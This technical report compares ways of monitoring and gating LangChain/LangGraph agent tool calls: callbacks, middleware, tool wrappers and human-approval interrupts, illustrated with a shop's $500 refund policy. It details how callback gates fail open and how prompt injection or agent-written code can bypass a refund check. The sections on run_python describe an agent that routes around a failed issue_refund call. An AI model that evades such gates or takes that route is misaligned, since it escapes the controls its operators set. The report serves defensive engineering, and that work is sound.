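# Security risks of using LangChain-style callbacks to monitor AI agents

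## What an agent callback is and what a monitor must guard against

A callback is a function that a programmer gives to a software framework, which calls it whenever a specified event happens. In frameworks for AI agents, these events are steps in the agent's work, such as a language model call starting, a database lookup ending or a payment function failing. *Callbacks*, a documentation page for the widely used agent framework LangChain, recommends the feature for logging, monitoring and streaming. Developers also use callbacks for security, because a function that receives every action seems like a natural place to inspect it, and some try to block bad actions from inside the callback.

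A monitor is code that judges an agent's actions, whether or not it can stop them. A gate is a check that holds an action until a person or a rule allows or refuses it. A program that flags odd refunds for an analyst to read later is a monitor but not a gate. It works by passive observation, which means it receives a report of the event but the event goes ahead regardless.

### The agent loop

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and sees their results. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments. LangChain's *create_agent*, the reference entry for the function that builds such agents, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the developer's system prompt followed by the messages so far. If the reply contains tool calls, the program runs those tools, adds each result to the messages and calls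 the model again. It stops when a reply contains no tool calls.

The model doesn't run tools itself. It writes a tool's name and arguments, and ordinary code then runs the tool, so there is always a gap between the request and the action. Every gate design tries to intervene in that gap. A single run can contain many such gaps, since LangChain's default limit for these agents is 9,999 steps, though it advises a lower limit in production.

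LangGraph is a lower-level framework, a runtime that LangChain describes as handling orchestration, durable execution and memory. LangChain is a higher-level library whose `create_agent` function runs on LangGraph. According to LangChain's *What's new in LangGraph v1*, this arrangement lets developers start with the high-level library and move to LangGraph for finer control. An agent built with `create_agent` is a graph, which LangChain's *Agents* describes as having a model node that calls the model, a tools node that executes tools, and connections that determine which node runs next. Developers can also add middleware, which is code that runs around a model or tool call.

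### Which events fire, and when

A callback handler is an object with one method for each event its author cares about. When an event occurs, the framework's callback manager calls the matching method on every registered handler. LangChain lists events by type, so the order below, for a run that uses one tool, follows from its description of the loop and the source code of its tool class.

| Event | When it fires | What the handler receives |
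|---|---|---|
| `on_chain_start` | The run begins | The inputs to the run |
| `on_chat_model_start` | The program is about to call the model | The messages |
| `on_llm_new_token` | The model emits a token (streaming only) | The token |
| `on_llm_end` | The model has finished its reply | The reply, with any tool calls in it |
| `on_tool_start` | A tool is about to run | The tool's name and description, and the arguments |
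| `on_tool_end` or `on_tool_error` | The tool has returned or failed | The output or the error |
| `on_chain_end` | The run is over | The final outputs |

The model events fire again after the tool returns its result and before the run ends, because the model has to read the result. "Chain" is LangChain's older word for a sequence of steps, and steps inside the graph can produce their own chain events. A model's reply may also request several tools at once, in which case their events can interleave. Each event carries a `run_id` and the identifier of its parent run, which a handler can use to assemble the events into a trace, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results.

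A monitor for dangerous actions depends on the tool events. In version 0.3 of the source code, LangChain calls `on_tool_start`, then checks the arguments against the tool's schema, then runs the tool. The handler therefore receives the arguments as the model wrote them, before any conversion. A developer can configure a tool to turn its own errors into a text result for the model. When such a tool fails in this way, LangChain calls `on_tool_end` and records the error as a status. A monitor that counts failures by `on_tool_error` alone will miss these failures, so it should also read the status.

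The list of events also includes `on_agent_action`, but LangChain's description of the `create_agent` loop does not mention it, so a developer should test whether it fires before relying on it. LangGraph adds `on_interrupt`, which fires when a graph pauses, and `on_resume`, which fires when it continues from a saved checkpoint. These events matter for human approval, which pauses the graph, but LangChain's *GraphCallbackHandler* specifies that only handlers inheriting from that class receive them. The JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Callbacks* uses different names, such as `handleToolStart` for `on_tool_start`, but the same registration rules.

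Those rules offer two places to register a handler:

```python
# At construction: receives the model's own events and no others
model = ChatOpenAI(model="gpt-5.4", callbacks=[handler])

# Per request: receives events from the agent and its children
agent.invoke(inputs, {"callbacks": [handler]})
```

A handler that a developer attaches to an object at construction covers only that object, while a handler passed with the request also covers everything the object calls. A handler attached only to the model at construction therefore receives `on_llm_end`, which shows which tool the model asked for, but never receives `on_tool_start`, because the tool is a separate object. `create_agent` has no callbacks parameter of its own, so developers usually register a handler for a whole agent by passing it with the request. When a tool runs, LangChain merges the handlers passed down from the request with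 those attached to the tool itself.

Registration is optional in both places. An agent with no handler at all runs perfectly well, and nothing in its output reveals the absence.

### A $500 refund

A shop might give its customer-support agent three tools. `lookup_order` reads an order from the shop's database, `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer, and `run_python` executes Python code, which the shop added so the agent could calculate partial refunds and shipping costs. Shop policy requires a human to approve refunds above $200.

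A customer writes that a $500 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's program passes the message to the agent along with a handler, and `on_chain_start` fires. Then `on_chat_model_start` fires with the system prompt and the complaint. The model replies with a request to call `lookup_order`, which only reads data, and `on_llm_end` passes that reply to the handler. The tools node picks up the request, and `on_tool_start` fires with the order number. The database returns the record, and `on_tool_end` fires with it.

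The model gets the order record and replies with a call to `issue_refund` for $500. The refund first appears as a proposed action in the `on_llm_end` event for this reply. Then `on_tool_start` fires with the order number and the amount. This is the last event before the refund is paid. The function contacts the payment provider, which pays the refund, and `on_tool_end` reports success. The agent makes one more model call to write the customer a note, and `on_chain_end` marks the end of the run.

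No human has approved the refund. The shop may well have written its policy into the system prompt, and the model may usually follow it, but LangChain tells developers that some policies cannot be left to a prompt and need deterministic enforcement. A check that enforces this policy has to run after the model replies and before the body of `issue_refund` runs. `on_tool_start` runs at the right time and receives the right information, but it has no obvious way to refuse the call. The tool's code does not check the handlers for a decision, and an exception raised in a handler stops the tool only if the handler's `raise_error` setting is on. That setting is off by default in LangChain's base class.

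### Four sources of failure

A check on refunds can fail because of an honest mistake, hostile text, hostile code, or code that the agent writes itself. Distinguishing these causes matters because a remedy for one may not work for another.

A monitor can fail without an attacker if a developer integrates it incorrectly. The developer might attach the handler to the model but forget the tools, or write a custom step that doesn't pass the request's callbacks to the objects it calls. LangChain warns developers to remember to pass them. In either case, the check may never run, and the $500 refund goes out. Testing can catch many of these mistakes. For example, a test that requests a $201 refund and fails unless the check holds it will expose a missing handler before customers encounter the problem.

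Prompt injection is text in the agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The text could be in the complaint, or in a note on the order that `lookup_order` returns, and it could make the model call `issue_refund` with an amount or recipient the shop would not have chosen. The surrounding code still runs as written, and the events fire as usual. A check that compares the amount with $200 works as well on this call as on a legitimate one, as long as it reads the call's arguments and ignores the model's justification for the refund.

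With the other two sources, the code around the check may itself be untrustworthy, and older work on computer security is useful here. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by many users at once, Anderson (1972) found that the controls in the machines of the day were meant to contain accidents and errors, because the designers had assumed a benign environment. These controls offered very little protection against someone who meant to defeat them.

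A malicious tool or dependency is the modern form of a trap door, which Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes as hidden code in an application that a collaborating user could activate with a particular string of characters. Vetting the application's programmers was not enough, because the trap door could just as easily be in the underlying software. An agent built on LangChain typically imports packages that its operator did not write, and they usually run in the same operating-system process as the callback handlers. A malicious package in that process can do harm without going through `issue_refund`. Vetting and pinning dependencies lowers the risk, but the packages still share a process with the check.

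An agent that can run code poses a related risk, but nobody has to plant anything. Anderson observed that a user who can write programs can use the computer itself to attack it. He thought that restricting users to queries and fixed transactions reduced this threat but did not remove it, because they could still probe for flaws with malformed commands and unexpected parameters. With only `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, the support agent is like a clerk at a transaction terminal, but `run_python` lets it act as a programmer. If its code can reach the payment provider, it can issue a refund without triggering an `issue_refund` event, and the handler receives only a `run_python` event with source code as the argument. The agent may do this without hostile intent, simply because `issue_refund` returned an error and it looked for another way to finish the job. The direct remedy is to keep the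 provider's credentials out of the code's reach.

### The reference monitor

Anderson's study also supplied a standard for judging this kind of check. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, and the study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. To work, a reference monitor must meet three requirements.

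1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

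Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system did much of its work with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as the check instead, then the check ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Much the same argument applies to callbacks, because a handler that depends on a framework to call it makes the framework part of the security mechanism.

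For the support agent, the program making the reference is the agent acting for a customer, and the resources are the three tools and whatever lies behind them. The refund policy requires somewhat more than Anderson's table, since permission depends on the value of an argument as well as the name of the tool. His concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, so it doesn't cover how the shop can verify that the person clicking "approve" is really a manager. It also assumes that a refused reference does not go through, which is an open question with callbacks. The standard for the rest of this report is therefore his three requirements, plus the requirement that a refusal actually blocks the reference.

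There are three views on where to enforce the refund policy. The first is that a callback can do it, using a handler that inspects the call at `on_tool_start` and raises an exception to stop it. The second is that callbacks should only observe, and that the check belongs at the tool call itself, either in middleware or in a wrapper that replaces the tool and decides whether to run the original. The third is that enforcement belongs outside the agent's process, because no check is safe in a process it shares with hostile packages or code that the agent wrote.

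## The case for blocking tool calls from a callback

A shop that already uses a callback handler for logging has most of what it needs to enforce its refund policy. The handler receives every refund request before the refund happens, and a few more lines of Python can compare the amount with $200. Several companies offer security products that work this way, and Microsoft released an open-source one in April 2026. Other vendors say that LangChain callbacks cannot stop a tool call. LangChain's source code shows that a callback can refuse one, but only if its author changes a default and avoids a few pitfalls.

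### What one handler can do

The main attraction of blocking tool calls from a callback is that it covers many tools with little work. A handler passed with the request covers the whole agent, so one class can apply the shop's rules to `lookup_order`, `issue_refund`, `run_python` and any tool the shop adds later. Nobody has to edit the tools themselves, which helps when a tool comes from someone else's package. The handler can also refuse any tool whose name is not on an approved list. If a colleague adds a `cancel_order` tool, it won't work until someone has chosen a rule for it, which is much safer than letting it run unchecked.

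LangChain also waits for the `on_tool_start` handler to finish before it runs the tool's body, so the handler has time to look up an order or search a table of approvals.

A handler also has access to facts that the model did not write. LangChain passes `on_tool_start` the run's metadata, which the application can set when it starts the run. If the shop puts the logged-in customer's account number there, the handler can refuse a refund on somebody else's order, even when a prompt injection has led the model to request it. LangChain's developers have also merged a change, listed in CodSpeed's *fix(core): pass `tool_call_id` to `on_tool_start` callback*, that gives the handler the ID of each tool call, so it can match its decision to the right call when the model requests two refunds in one reply.

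Finally, the rule is deterministic, so the same call always gets the same result. An angry or cleverly worded complaint may change the model's tool call, but the rule will still block a request for 500 if the limit is 200. Putting the limit in the system prompt doesn't guarantee this.

### How the callback manager handles a refusal

Whether a refusal has any effect depends on `handle_event`, a function of about 80 lines in LangChain's core library. The callback manager uses it to deliver events in synchronous code, which finishes each call before it starts the next. Supermodel's *handle_event()*, a page from a service that documents code repositories, reproduces the function from an early-2026 copy of version 1.x. For a tool event, it amounts to this:

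```python
# Simplified from handle_event
pending = []
try:
    for handler in handlers:
        try:
            result = handler.on_tool_start(...)
            if is_coroutine(result):
                pending.append(result)   # an async check that has not run yet
        except NotImplementedError:
            log_warning()                # ignores raise_error
        except Exception:
            log_warning()
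            if handler.raise_error:
                raise
finally:
    run_and_log_errors(pending)          # also ignores raise_error
```

The code checks the handler's return value only to see whether it is a coroutine, the unfinished work that Python produces when a program calls an asynchronous function. LangChain discards any other return value, so a handler that returns `False` or "deny" has the same effect as one that returns nothing. Developers used to other frameworks could easily get this wrong. For example, trpc-group's *Callbacks* documents a Go framework in which a callback that runs before a tool call can replace the call by returning its own response.

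In LangChain, a handler has to raise an exception to stop a tool call. `handle_event` catches the exception, logs a warning and checks the handler's `raise_error` attribute. If the attribute is true, `handle_event` raises the exception again, which stops the call before the tool's body runs. If it is false, `handle_event` moves on to the next handler and eventually returns normally. `raise_error` defaults to false in both the base handler class and the asynchronous one.

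This default makes sense for logging, because a full disk on a shop's log server shouldn't stop customers from getting refunds. For a gate, the same default is fail-open, meaning an error in the check lets the action through. It is worse than an ordinary fail-open design because a deliberate refusal also counts as an error, so the refused action goes through too.

Turning on `raise_error` does not make LangChain re-raise every exception from a handler. LangChain uses Python's `NotImplementedError` to recognise handlers that lack a method for chat models, so `handle_event` catches it separately, without checking `raise_error`. Programmers often raise this exception as a placeholder in unfinished functions. If the shop's gate calls a `check_currency` function that still contains this placeholder, the error is logged and the refund goes ahead. Developers can fix this by defining an exception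 class for the gate and converting every other error inside the handler into that class.

These rules have changed little over time. LangChain's source code contains the same logic in versions 0.2 and 0.3, although 0.3 shares a pool of threads where 0.2 created a new thread. According to Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the core library had reached version 1.8.4 by 19 November 2026. LangChain's *ahandle_event*, the reference entry for the asynchronous counterpart in version 1.8, still gives the return type as `None`, so the function cannot return a verdict to the tool. The return type doesn't show how the function handles exceptions, however, so a team on 1.8 should test `raise_error` before relying on it.

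### The $500 refund with `raise_error` off and on

A gate for the shop's policy could look like this:

```python
class RefundNeedsApproval(Exception):
    pass

class RefundGate(BaseCallbackHandler):
    raise_error = True    # the default is False

    def on_tool_start(self, serialized, input_str, *, inputs=None, **kwargs):
        if serialized["name"] == "issue_refund":
            # The model may have written the amount as text
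            if Decimal(str(inputs["amount"])) > 200:
                raise RefundNeedsApproval("Refund needs a manager")
```

Suppose the developer forgot the `raise_error` line. The model generates a tool call for a $500 refund, the tools node receives it, and LangChain passes the `on_tool_start` event to `handle_event`. `RefundGate` reads the amount and raises `RefundNeedsApproval`. `handle_event` logs the error in `RefundGate.on_tool_start` and, because `raise_error` is false, passes the event to any remaining handlers. The tool then checks its arguments against the schema, contacts the payment provider and pays the customer $500, even though `RefundGate` raised the exception before the tool ran.

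With `raise_error` on, the run is the same up to and including the log entry, but `handle_event` then re-raises the exception. This stops the tool call before the body of `issue_refund` starts, so the program never contacts the payment provider.

LangChain logs the warning before it reads `raise_error`, so both runs leave the same warning in the log. An engineer who finds the warning can't tell whether the gate stopped the refund or the refund went through anyway. A test of the gate should therefore check that no $201 refund appears in the payment provider's test account.

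A refused tool call can also go unrecorded. Once `handle_event` raises the exception, it does not deliver the event to handlers later in the list. Future AGI, a vendor of monitoring tools, notes that the tracer for LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product, is a callback handler. If a tracer comes after the gate, it receives no start event for the refused refund, which is probably the event a security team most wants to see. The shop can register its audit logger before the gate, or have the gate write its own record before it raises the exception.

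The calling program also has to catch the exception, or the whole run fails and the user sees an error page. In an example from Waxell's *Policy & Governance*, the calling program catches the vendor's `PolicyViolationError` and prints the reason for the block. Some frameworks wrap the original exception in their own error type, so the calling program may have to search the chain of causes to find it. If the model requested several tools in one reply, some may have finished before the callback blocked another, and the exception does not undo them.

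The shop's policy lets a manager approve refunds above $200, but an exception can only refuse them. The handler could wait inside `on_tool_start` until a manager responds, but that might tie up a thread overnight, and a restart would lose the request. A more practical gate saves a request for approval and then raises the exception. Once the manager approves, the shop runs the agent again, and the gate finds the approval and lets the refund through. The saved approval should specify the order and the amount and work only once, so that approval for a $500 refund can't authorise a $5,000 one later.

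### Asynchronous handlers and `run_inline`

Many production agents use asynchronous code, which lets one process serve other customers while it waits for a model or a database. An application starts such an agent with `ainvoke` instead of `invoke`, and LangChain delivers events through `ahandle_event`.

This function first runs the handlers whose `run_inline` attribute is true, one at a time, then starts the others together. In Supermodel's *_ahandle_event_for_handler()*, LangChain awaits an asynchronous method. It calls an ordinary method directly if `run_inline` is true and otherwise sends it to a worker thread. In each case, it waits for the result and applies the `raise_error` setting.

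`run_inline`, which LangChain's *run_inline* lists as false by default, affects the order in which handlers run, not whether a gate can block. It does so only in asynchronous code, because the synchronous `handle_event` never reads it. If an inline gate raises an exception, the handlers that are not inline never start. A gate that is not inline starts alongside the loggers, so its exception can stop the tool while they are still writing.

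Order matters most for handlers that keep state between events. LangChain's developers changed the asynchronous manager to respect `run_inline` across several prompts at once, partly to preserve context for such handlers, as SemanticDiff shows. A shop that limits each customer's daily refunds has a related problem, since two simultaneous refunds could both be checked against the total before either is added to it. A handler setting is a weak defence against this, particularly if the shop runs several copies of the agent. Checking and updating the total in a single database transaction would be better.

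The problem is worse when synchronous code calls an asynchronous handler. `handle_event` calls the handler's method and receives a coroutine, but none of the check has run yet. It adds the coroutine to a list, which it later passes to another function, reproduced in Supermodel's *_run_coros()*. That function runs each coroutine, catches any exception and logs it as an error in a callback coroutine. It can't read `raise_error` because it receives the coroutines without their handlers.

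Adding one word to the shop's code could cause this failure. If a developer changes `def on_tool_start` to `async def on_tool_start` and still starts the agent with `invoke`, LangChain runs the check and waits for it to finish. But when the check raises its exception, LangChain only logs it, even with `raise_error` on, and the customer receives $500.

A bug report on Good First Issue, a site that lists open issues in software projects, describes this behaviour. An asynchronous tracer worked with `ainvoke`, but with `invoke` its errors appeared only in the log. Using `ainvoke` everywhere may not fully fix this, because an asynchronous application can still run an ordinary Python function through synchronous code on a worker thread. The result depends on how LangChain runs the tool, so a test should use the real `issue_refund` function and start the agent the way production does.

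The safest choice is an ordinary method with `raise_error` on, since both delivery functions honour it.

| What the handler does | Through `handle_event` (synchronous) | Through `ahandle_event` (asynchronous) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns `False` | The tool runs | The tool runs |
| Ordinary method raises, `raise_error` off | The tool runs | The tool runs |
| Ordinary method raises, `raise_error` on | **The tool does not run** | **The tool does not run** |
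| Asynchronous method raises, `raise_error` on | The tool runs | **The tool does not run** |
| Either kind raises `NotImplementedError`, `raise_error` on | The tool runs | The tool runs |

### Why vendors disagree

Future AGI calls LangChain callbacks "intentionally observer-only". *Blocking spend at execution layer*, a post on LangChain's forum, makes the same claim and proposes a new hook to stop agents that run up a bill by retrying the same failed step. But APort's handler raises an exception in `on_tool_start` to block a tool. Enkrypt AI's handler logs violations without blocking when the customer turns off `raise_on_violation`, and Waxell's has an `enforce_policy` option.

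The dispatch code explains how both groups could have reached their conclusions. By default, the tool runs even if a handler returns `False` or raises an exception, so a developer who tries either may reasonably conclude that callbacks can only observe, but with `raise_error` turned on, the exception stops the tool. Future AGI's description is a fair account of the default behavior and of the uses LangChain recommends for callbacks, but it is too strong as a claim about what callbacks can do.

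Some of the disagreement is only about particular products. Veto states that its callback handler does not block tool calls, and it sells a replacement for the tools node that does. Arcjet's *LangChain agent guard* states that the company's callback handlers can't block a call but its tool guard and middleware can. Both companies designed their callback handlers only to observe, which doesn't show that a different handler couldn't block a call.

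A vendor's "block" option may not be enough to stop a tool call, because it makes the handler raise an exception, but LangChain's `raise_error` setting determines whether that exception reaches the tool. Buyers should check the setting before any purchase by printing `handler.raise_error`, which takes one line of Python. APort's customers should also check whether their tools run synchronously or asynchronously, because APort builds on the asynchronous handler class. APort warns in its documentation that tool callbacks can be unreliable in some agent setups and tells customers to test their own. Running an asynchronous check in synchronous code would be one cause.

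Even some vendors that block tool calls from callbacks don't rely on callbacks alone. Agent Assembly combines its callback handler with an interceptor around the tools. Interven sells a callback for LangGraph along with helpers for patterns that "the bare callback can't reach", such as custom nodes. A callback can't block a tool call if it receives no event for that call, and these additions suggest that customers build agents where this happens.

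LangChain could make it easier to block tool calls from a callback by supplying a handler with suitable defaults. A contributor has proposed one for authorising tool calls, listed in CodSpeed's *feat(core): GovernanceCallbackHandler for tool execution authorization*. But the feature that LangChain itself added in version 1.5 to block risky tool calls is middleware.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

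Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a much larger system, a set of seven open-source packages, that connects to LangChain in the same way. According to the announcement, the toolkit attaches to extension points that agent frameworks already have, such as callback handlers in LangChain and middleware in Microsoft's own Agent Framework.

The package most relevant to refunds is Agent OS, a policy engine. It checks a proposed action against written rules and allows or denies it before it runs. Operators can write the rules in YAML, a common format for configuration files, or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar. This separates the rules from the agent's code, so the shop's finance team could review a $200 limit without reading Python. The engine is easy to run in many copies because it is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between decisions.

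Microsoft puts the engine's latency below 0.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. According to its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, this figure covers only rule evaluation. Microsoft says a single agent in a single process has no further overhead, but that users should expect 5 to 50 milliseconds for each message exchange between agents in a distributed system, mostly for cryptographic checks and the network. A call to a language model often takes seconds, so neither figure is a good reason to skip the check.

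The toolkit's maintainers openly acknowledge that the engine allows every action if nobody loads any rules. A developer could install the toolkit, forget the policy files and see a dashboard that lists the agent as "governed" even though nothing restricts it. Microsoft credits this finding to an outside security review by Periculo. Strict mode fixes the problem by blocking every action that no rule allows, and the `agt audit` command can detect permissive defaults.

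The engine fails closed, denying the action if it hits a runtime error during evaluation. In LangChain, however, a callback can block a tool call only by raising an exception, and the exception stops the call only if `raise_error` is on. Microsoft's announcement does not specify how its LangChain integration sets `raise_error`. If it were off, the refund would be paid even though the engine had denied it. Adopters should test a prohibited call through the complete agent, because testing the engine alone would miss this failure.

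Checking each action separately can also miss harm caused by a combination of allowed actions. In Microsoft's example, a policy allows an agent to read a customer database and send Slack messages, so the agent can post the customer list in a public channel without breaking a rule. Similarly, a customer of the shop could get five refunds of $199. The toolkit can cap the number of tool calls, but a cap low enough to prevent this might also interrupt legitimate work. Keeping a running total of each customer's refunds would address the problem directly.

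The toolkit's audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. The shop therefore still has to compare allowed refunds in the log with the payment provider's records. The toolkit also doesn't track which API keys an agent holds. The maintainers classify it as application-layer middleware, although the announcement compares the policy engine to an operating system's kernel, and they recommend containers and network restrictions beneath it. The shop would need both for `run_python`, because the code it runs may share a process with the gate.

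Microsoft also argues that security should be part of the execution path, because people tend not to adopt optional security. Since LangChain's callbacks are optional, the shop could allow only one function in its codebase to start the support agent. That function would attach the gate to every request and would not start the agent if `raise_error` is off.

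## The case for using callbacks only to observe

The second view is that developers should use callbacks only for logging and tracing. The decision to allow a tool call belongs in code that holds the call and runs it only after a check passes.

The strongest reason to use callbacks only to observe is that a crash in a callback's check tends to let the tool call, such as a refund, go ahead. After `on_tool_start`, the tool runs unless an exception reaches it. A crash in a middleware check tends to stop the call, because the tool runs only if the middleware calls it.

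Developers have run into the limits of callbacks outside security too. Ariso's *Ivan's Inferences #2*, a company blog post in favour of middleware, says callbacks gave developers "hooks, but not control". In its example, a calendar booking should trigger a video call, but the callback could only detect the booking and offered no clean way to act on it.

### Middleware around the tool call

LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes hooks that run at fixed points, such as after each model reply, and hooks that wrap a model call or a tool call. `wrap_tool_call` is the useful hook for a gate. It receives the request and a function that runs the tool, and it can call that function once, several times for retries, or not at all. The documentation names this function `handler`, but it is unrelated to callback handlers, so the code below calls it `run_tool`.

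```python
@wrap_tool_call
def refund_gate(request, run_tool):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] == "issue_refund":
        if Decimal(str(call["args"]["amount"])) > 200:
            return ToolMessage(
                content="Refund not issued. A manager must approve it.",
                tool_call_id=call["id"],
                status="error",
            )
    return run_tool(request)
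```

When the model requests a $500 refund, LangChain calls `refund_gate` before running `issue_refund`. The function checks the amount and returns a `ToolMessage`, the type of message that carries a tool's result to the model. It never calls `run_tool`, so the body of `issue_refund` doesn't start. The model receives the refusal as input and can then tell the customer that a manager has to approve the refund. In the callback version, the exception ends the run before the model receives the reason for the refusal.

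If the model leaves out the amount, Python raises an exception before it reaches `run_tool`, and no money goes out. LangChain's *wrap_tool_call* specifies that exceptions propagate unless `handle_tool_errors` is configured on the tools node. No setting equivalent to `raise_error` can let the payment through after the failure. LangChain advises against letting middleware errors crash the agent, which is sensible for caching or logging. But a developer who writes a gate that catches every error and then runs the tool anyway reintroduces the problem, because the check fails open. The gate should catch the error and return a refusal.

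The order of the middleware list also matters. The first middleware wraps all the others, and LangChain recommends putting critical middleware first. But any middleware can modify a request before passing it on. If a later one converts the amount to another currency, a check at the front of the list will have checked a different number from the one the tool receives. An amount check is safer at the end of the list, just before the tool.

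LangChain's *awrap_tool_call* documents the separate method that asynchronous agents use. A shop that starts its agent with both `invoke` and `ainvoke` should write both methods and test a $201 refund through each.

`refund_gate` covers only the tools that this agent's tools node runs. It doesn't cover a custom graph node that calls the refund function directly or a second agent with its own tools node, and it can't check what happens inside code that `run_python` executes. A callback handler does cover the second agent if the first agent calls it and the code passes the callbacks along. But somebody has to remember to add the callback handler to every request, whereas the developer builds middleware into the agent once.

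### Tool wrappers

A team that builds its own LangGraph graph can use the same check without `create_agent`. LangChain's *ToolNode*, the reference entry for LangGraph's ready-made component for running tools, lists a `wrap_tool_call` parameter. This parameter takes a developer's function, which, like middleware, receives the request and a callable that executes the tool. According to LangChain's *tool node*, `create_agent` uses this component internally, and LangChain recommends `create_agent` for standard agents.

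A developer can also put the check in the tool itself, by giving the agent a replacement that decides whether to run the original:

```python
@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: Decimal) -> str:
    """Refund a customer's order."""
    if amount > 200:
        return "Refund not issued. A manager must approve it."
    return pay_refund(order_id, amount)
```

This check runs in every agent that uses the tool. LangChain checks the arguments against the schema before the function runs, so `amount` is a number, not text. A refused attempt also produces an ordinary `on_tool_start` event, which it doesn't when middleware refuses it. However, the refusal looks like a successful result, so a log that records only the status will show it as a refund. The wrapper protects only this tool, and any code that imports `pay_refund` directly bypasses it.

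### Interrupts

LangGraph's `interrupt()` function can wait for a manager's approval, which none of the code so far can do. A developer calls it inside a graph node or a tool. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that LangGraph then saves the graph's state through a checkpointer, a component that writes it to storage, and returns a description of the pending action to the calling program. The graph waits indefinitely until the program supplies an answer with the same thread ID, and `interrupt()` then returns that answer.

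An interrupt doesn't tie up a thread while waiting for a manager, as a callback does, and the request survives a restart if the checkpointer writes to a database rather than to memory.

An interrupt has no standard way to refuse an action, so the developer decides what happens when a reviewer says no. In LangChain's example of an email tool, the function returns "Email cancelled by user" to the model. An interrupt also pauses only the node or tool that contains it, so a route through the graph that doesn't reach it gets no review.

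LangGraph implements the pause by raising an exception, as `RefundGate` does, but LangGraph's runtime expects the exception and catches it. LangChain warns developers not to put a broad `try`/`except` around the call, because it would catch the exception first and the graph would not pause. If the payment came next in the same function, it could go ahead without an answer.

When LangGraph resumes after an interrupt, it restarts the whole node from its first line. A payment placed before the interrupt would happen twice, so the payment has to come after it. LangChain also recommends reading external data again after a long pause. If the request waits over a weekend, for example, a colleague may already have refunded the same coffee machine by phone.

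### Human-approval middleware

LangChain packages this mechanism as ready-made middleware. As LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* explains, the developer lists the tools that need review and can add a `when` function that looks at the arguments. The complete refund policy is then short:

```python
def over_limit(request):
    return Decimal(str(request.tool_call["args"]["amount"])) > 200

approval = HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
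    interrupt_on={
        "issue_refund": {
            "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
            "when": over_limit,
        }
    },
    interrupt_mode="per_call",
)
```

A $150 refund runs without a pause. For a $500 refund, the middleware interrupts the run and the manager sees the tool's name and arguments. If she rejects the refund, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives a message with an error status and her reason. If she gives no reason, the model receives a default message that the tool did not run and that it should not retry unless the user asks.

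The code leaves out two other decisions that LangChain offers. With `edit`, the manager could change the amount, and with `respond`, her text would replace the tool's result and the model would treat it as a success. If she typed "no" into a `respond` box, the agent might tell the customer that the refund was on its way. LangChain tells developers not to use `respond` for denials. According to LangChain's *human in the loop*, the middleware in the JavaScript edition marks messages from `reject` and `respond` with metadata, so a program can distinguish them from real tool output.

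The `interrupt_mode` setting is also worth changing from its default. In the default batched mode, one interrupt lists every call in the model's reply that needs review, and the program must answer with a list in the same order. If the program mixes up the order, it could apply the approval for a $250 refund to a $5,000 one. In per-call mode, each answer identifies the interrupt it belongs to. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release. However, if the program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their interrupts still appear to be pending. Answering those interrupts again runs the tools a second time, which could issue a refund twice. Sending one answer at a time avoids this problem.

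LangChain runs the `when` function again after the manager answers. If it returns `False` the second time, LangChain ignores the answer and runs the tool, even if the manager rejected the call. Suppose `over_limit` read the limit from a database, and the finance team raised the limit to $600 while the $500 refund was waiting for a manager's review. If the manager then rejected the refund, the customer would still get the money. The `when` function should therefore depend only on the call's arguments, as it does above.

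This middleware pauses only the tools on its list. If a colleague adds a `cancel_order` tool, it runs without review until somebody lists it. The shop also has to verify who is answering, because the answer is data that the calling program passes to LangGraph. If another system handles approvals, LangChain suggests treating the answer as a sign that the operator has returned, then looking up the decision in that system.

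| Mechanism | What it holds | What the model receives after a refusal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wrap_tool_call` middleware | Each tool call | A message that the developer writes | Anything outside this agent's tools node |
| Tool wrapper | One tool | The wrapper's return value | Other tools and direct calls to the original function |
| `interrupt()` | The node or tool that contains it | Whatever the developer's code returns | Routes that don't reach the interrupt |
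| Human-approval middleware | Listed tools that meet the condition | An error message with the reviewer's reason | Unlisted tools and calls where `when` returns `False` |

### Held and observed operations in AgenticRV

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, formally defined the distinction between holding and observing and built a Python package, AgenticRV, around it. RV stands for runtime verification, which means checking a running program against a written specification. The package connects monitors to LangGraph, to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tool servers, and to Agent2Agent, a protocol for delegating tasks to other agents.

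In AgenticRV, a decision event holds an operation until the monitors return their results, while an observation event only reports it. Both kinds can come before the operation. For example, if the developer has configured the connection only to observe, an event can report an MCP request before it goes out but can't hold it. Similarly, LangChain's `on_tool_start` comes before a tool call, such as a refund, but by default can't hold it.

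| System | Operation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Starting a wrapped graph, an explicit state update, a call to a guarded tool | Held |
| LangGraph | Nodes, subgraphs, visible routes, model calls and tokens, retrievers, state reads, checkpoints, interrupts, retries, custom events, completions and errors | Observed |
| MCP | Wrapped initialisation, tool calls and resource reads | Held or observed, depending on the mode |
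| MCP | Negotiated capabilities, results, errors and cancellations | Observed |

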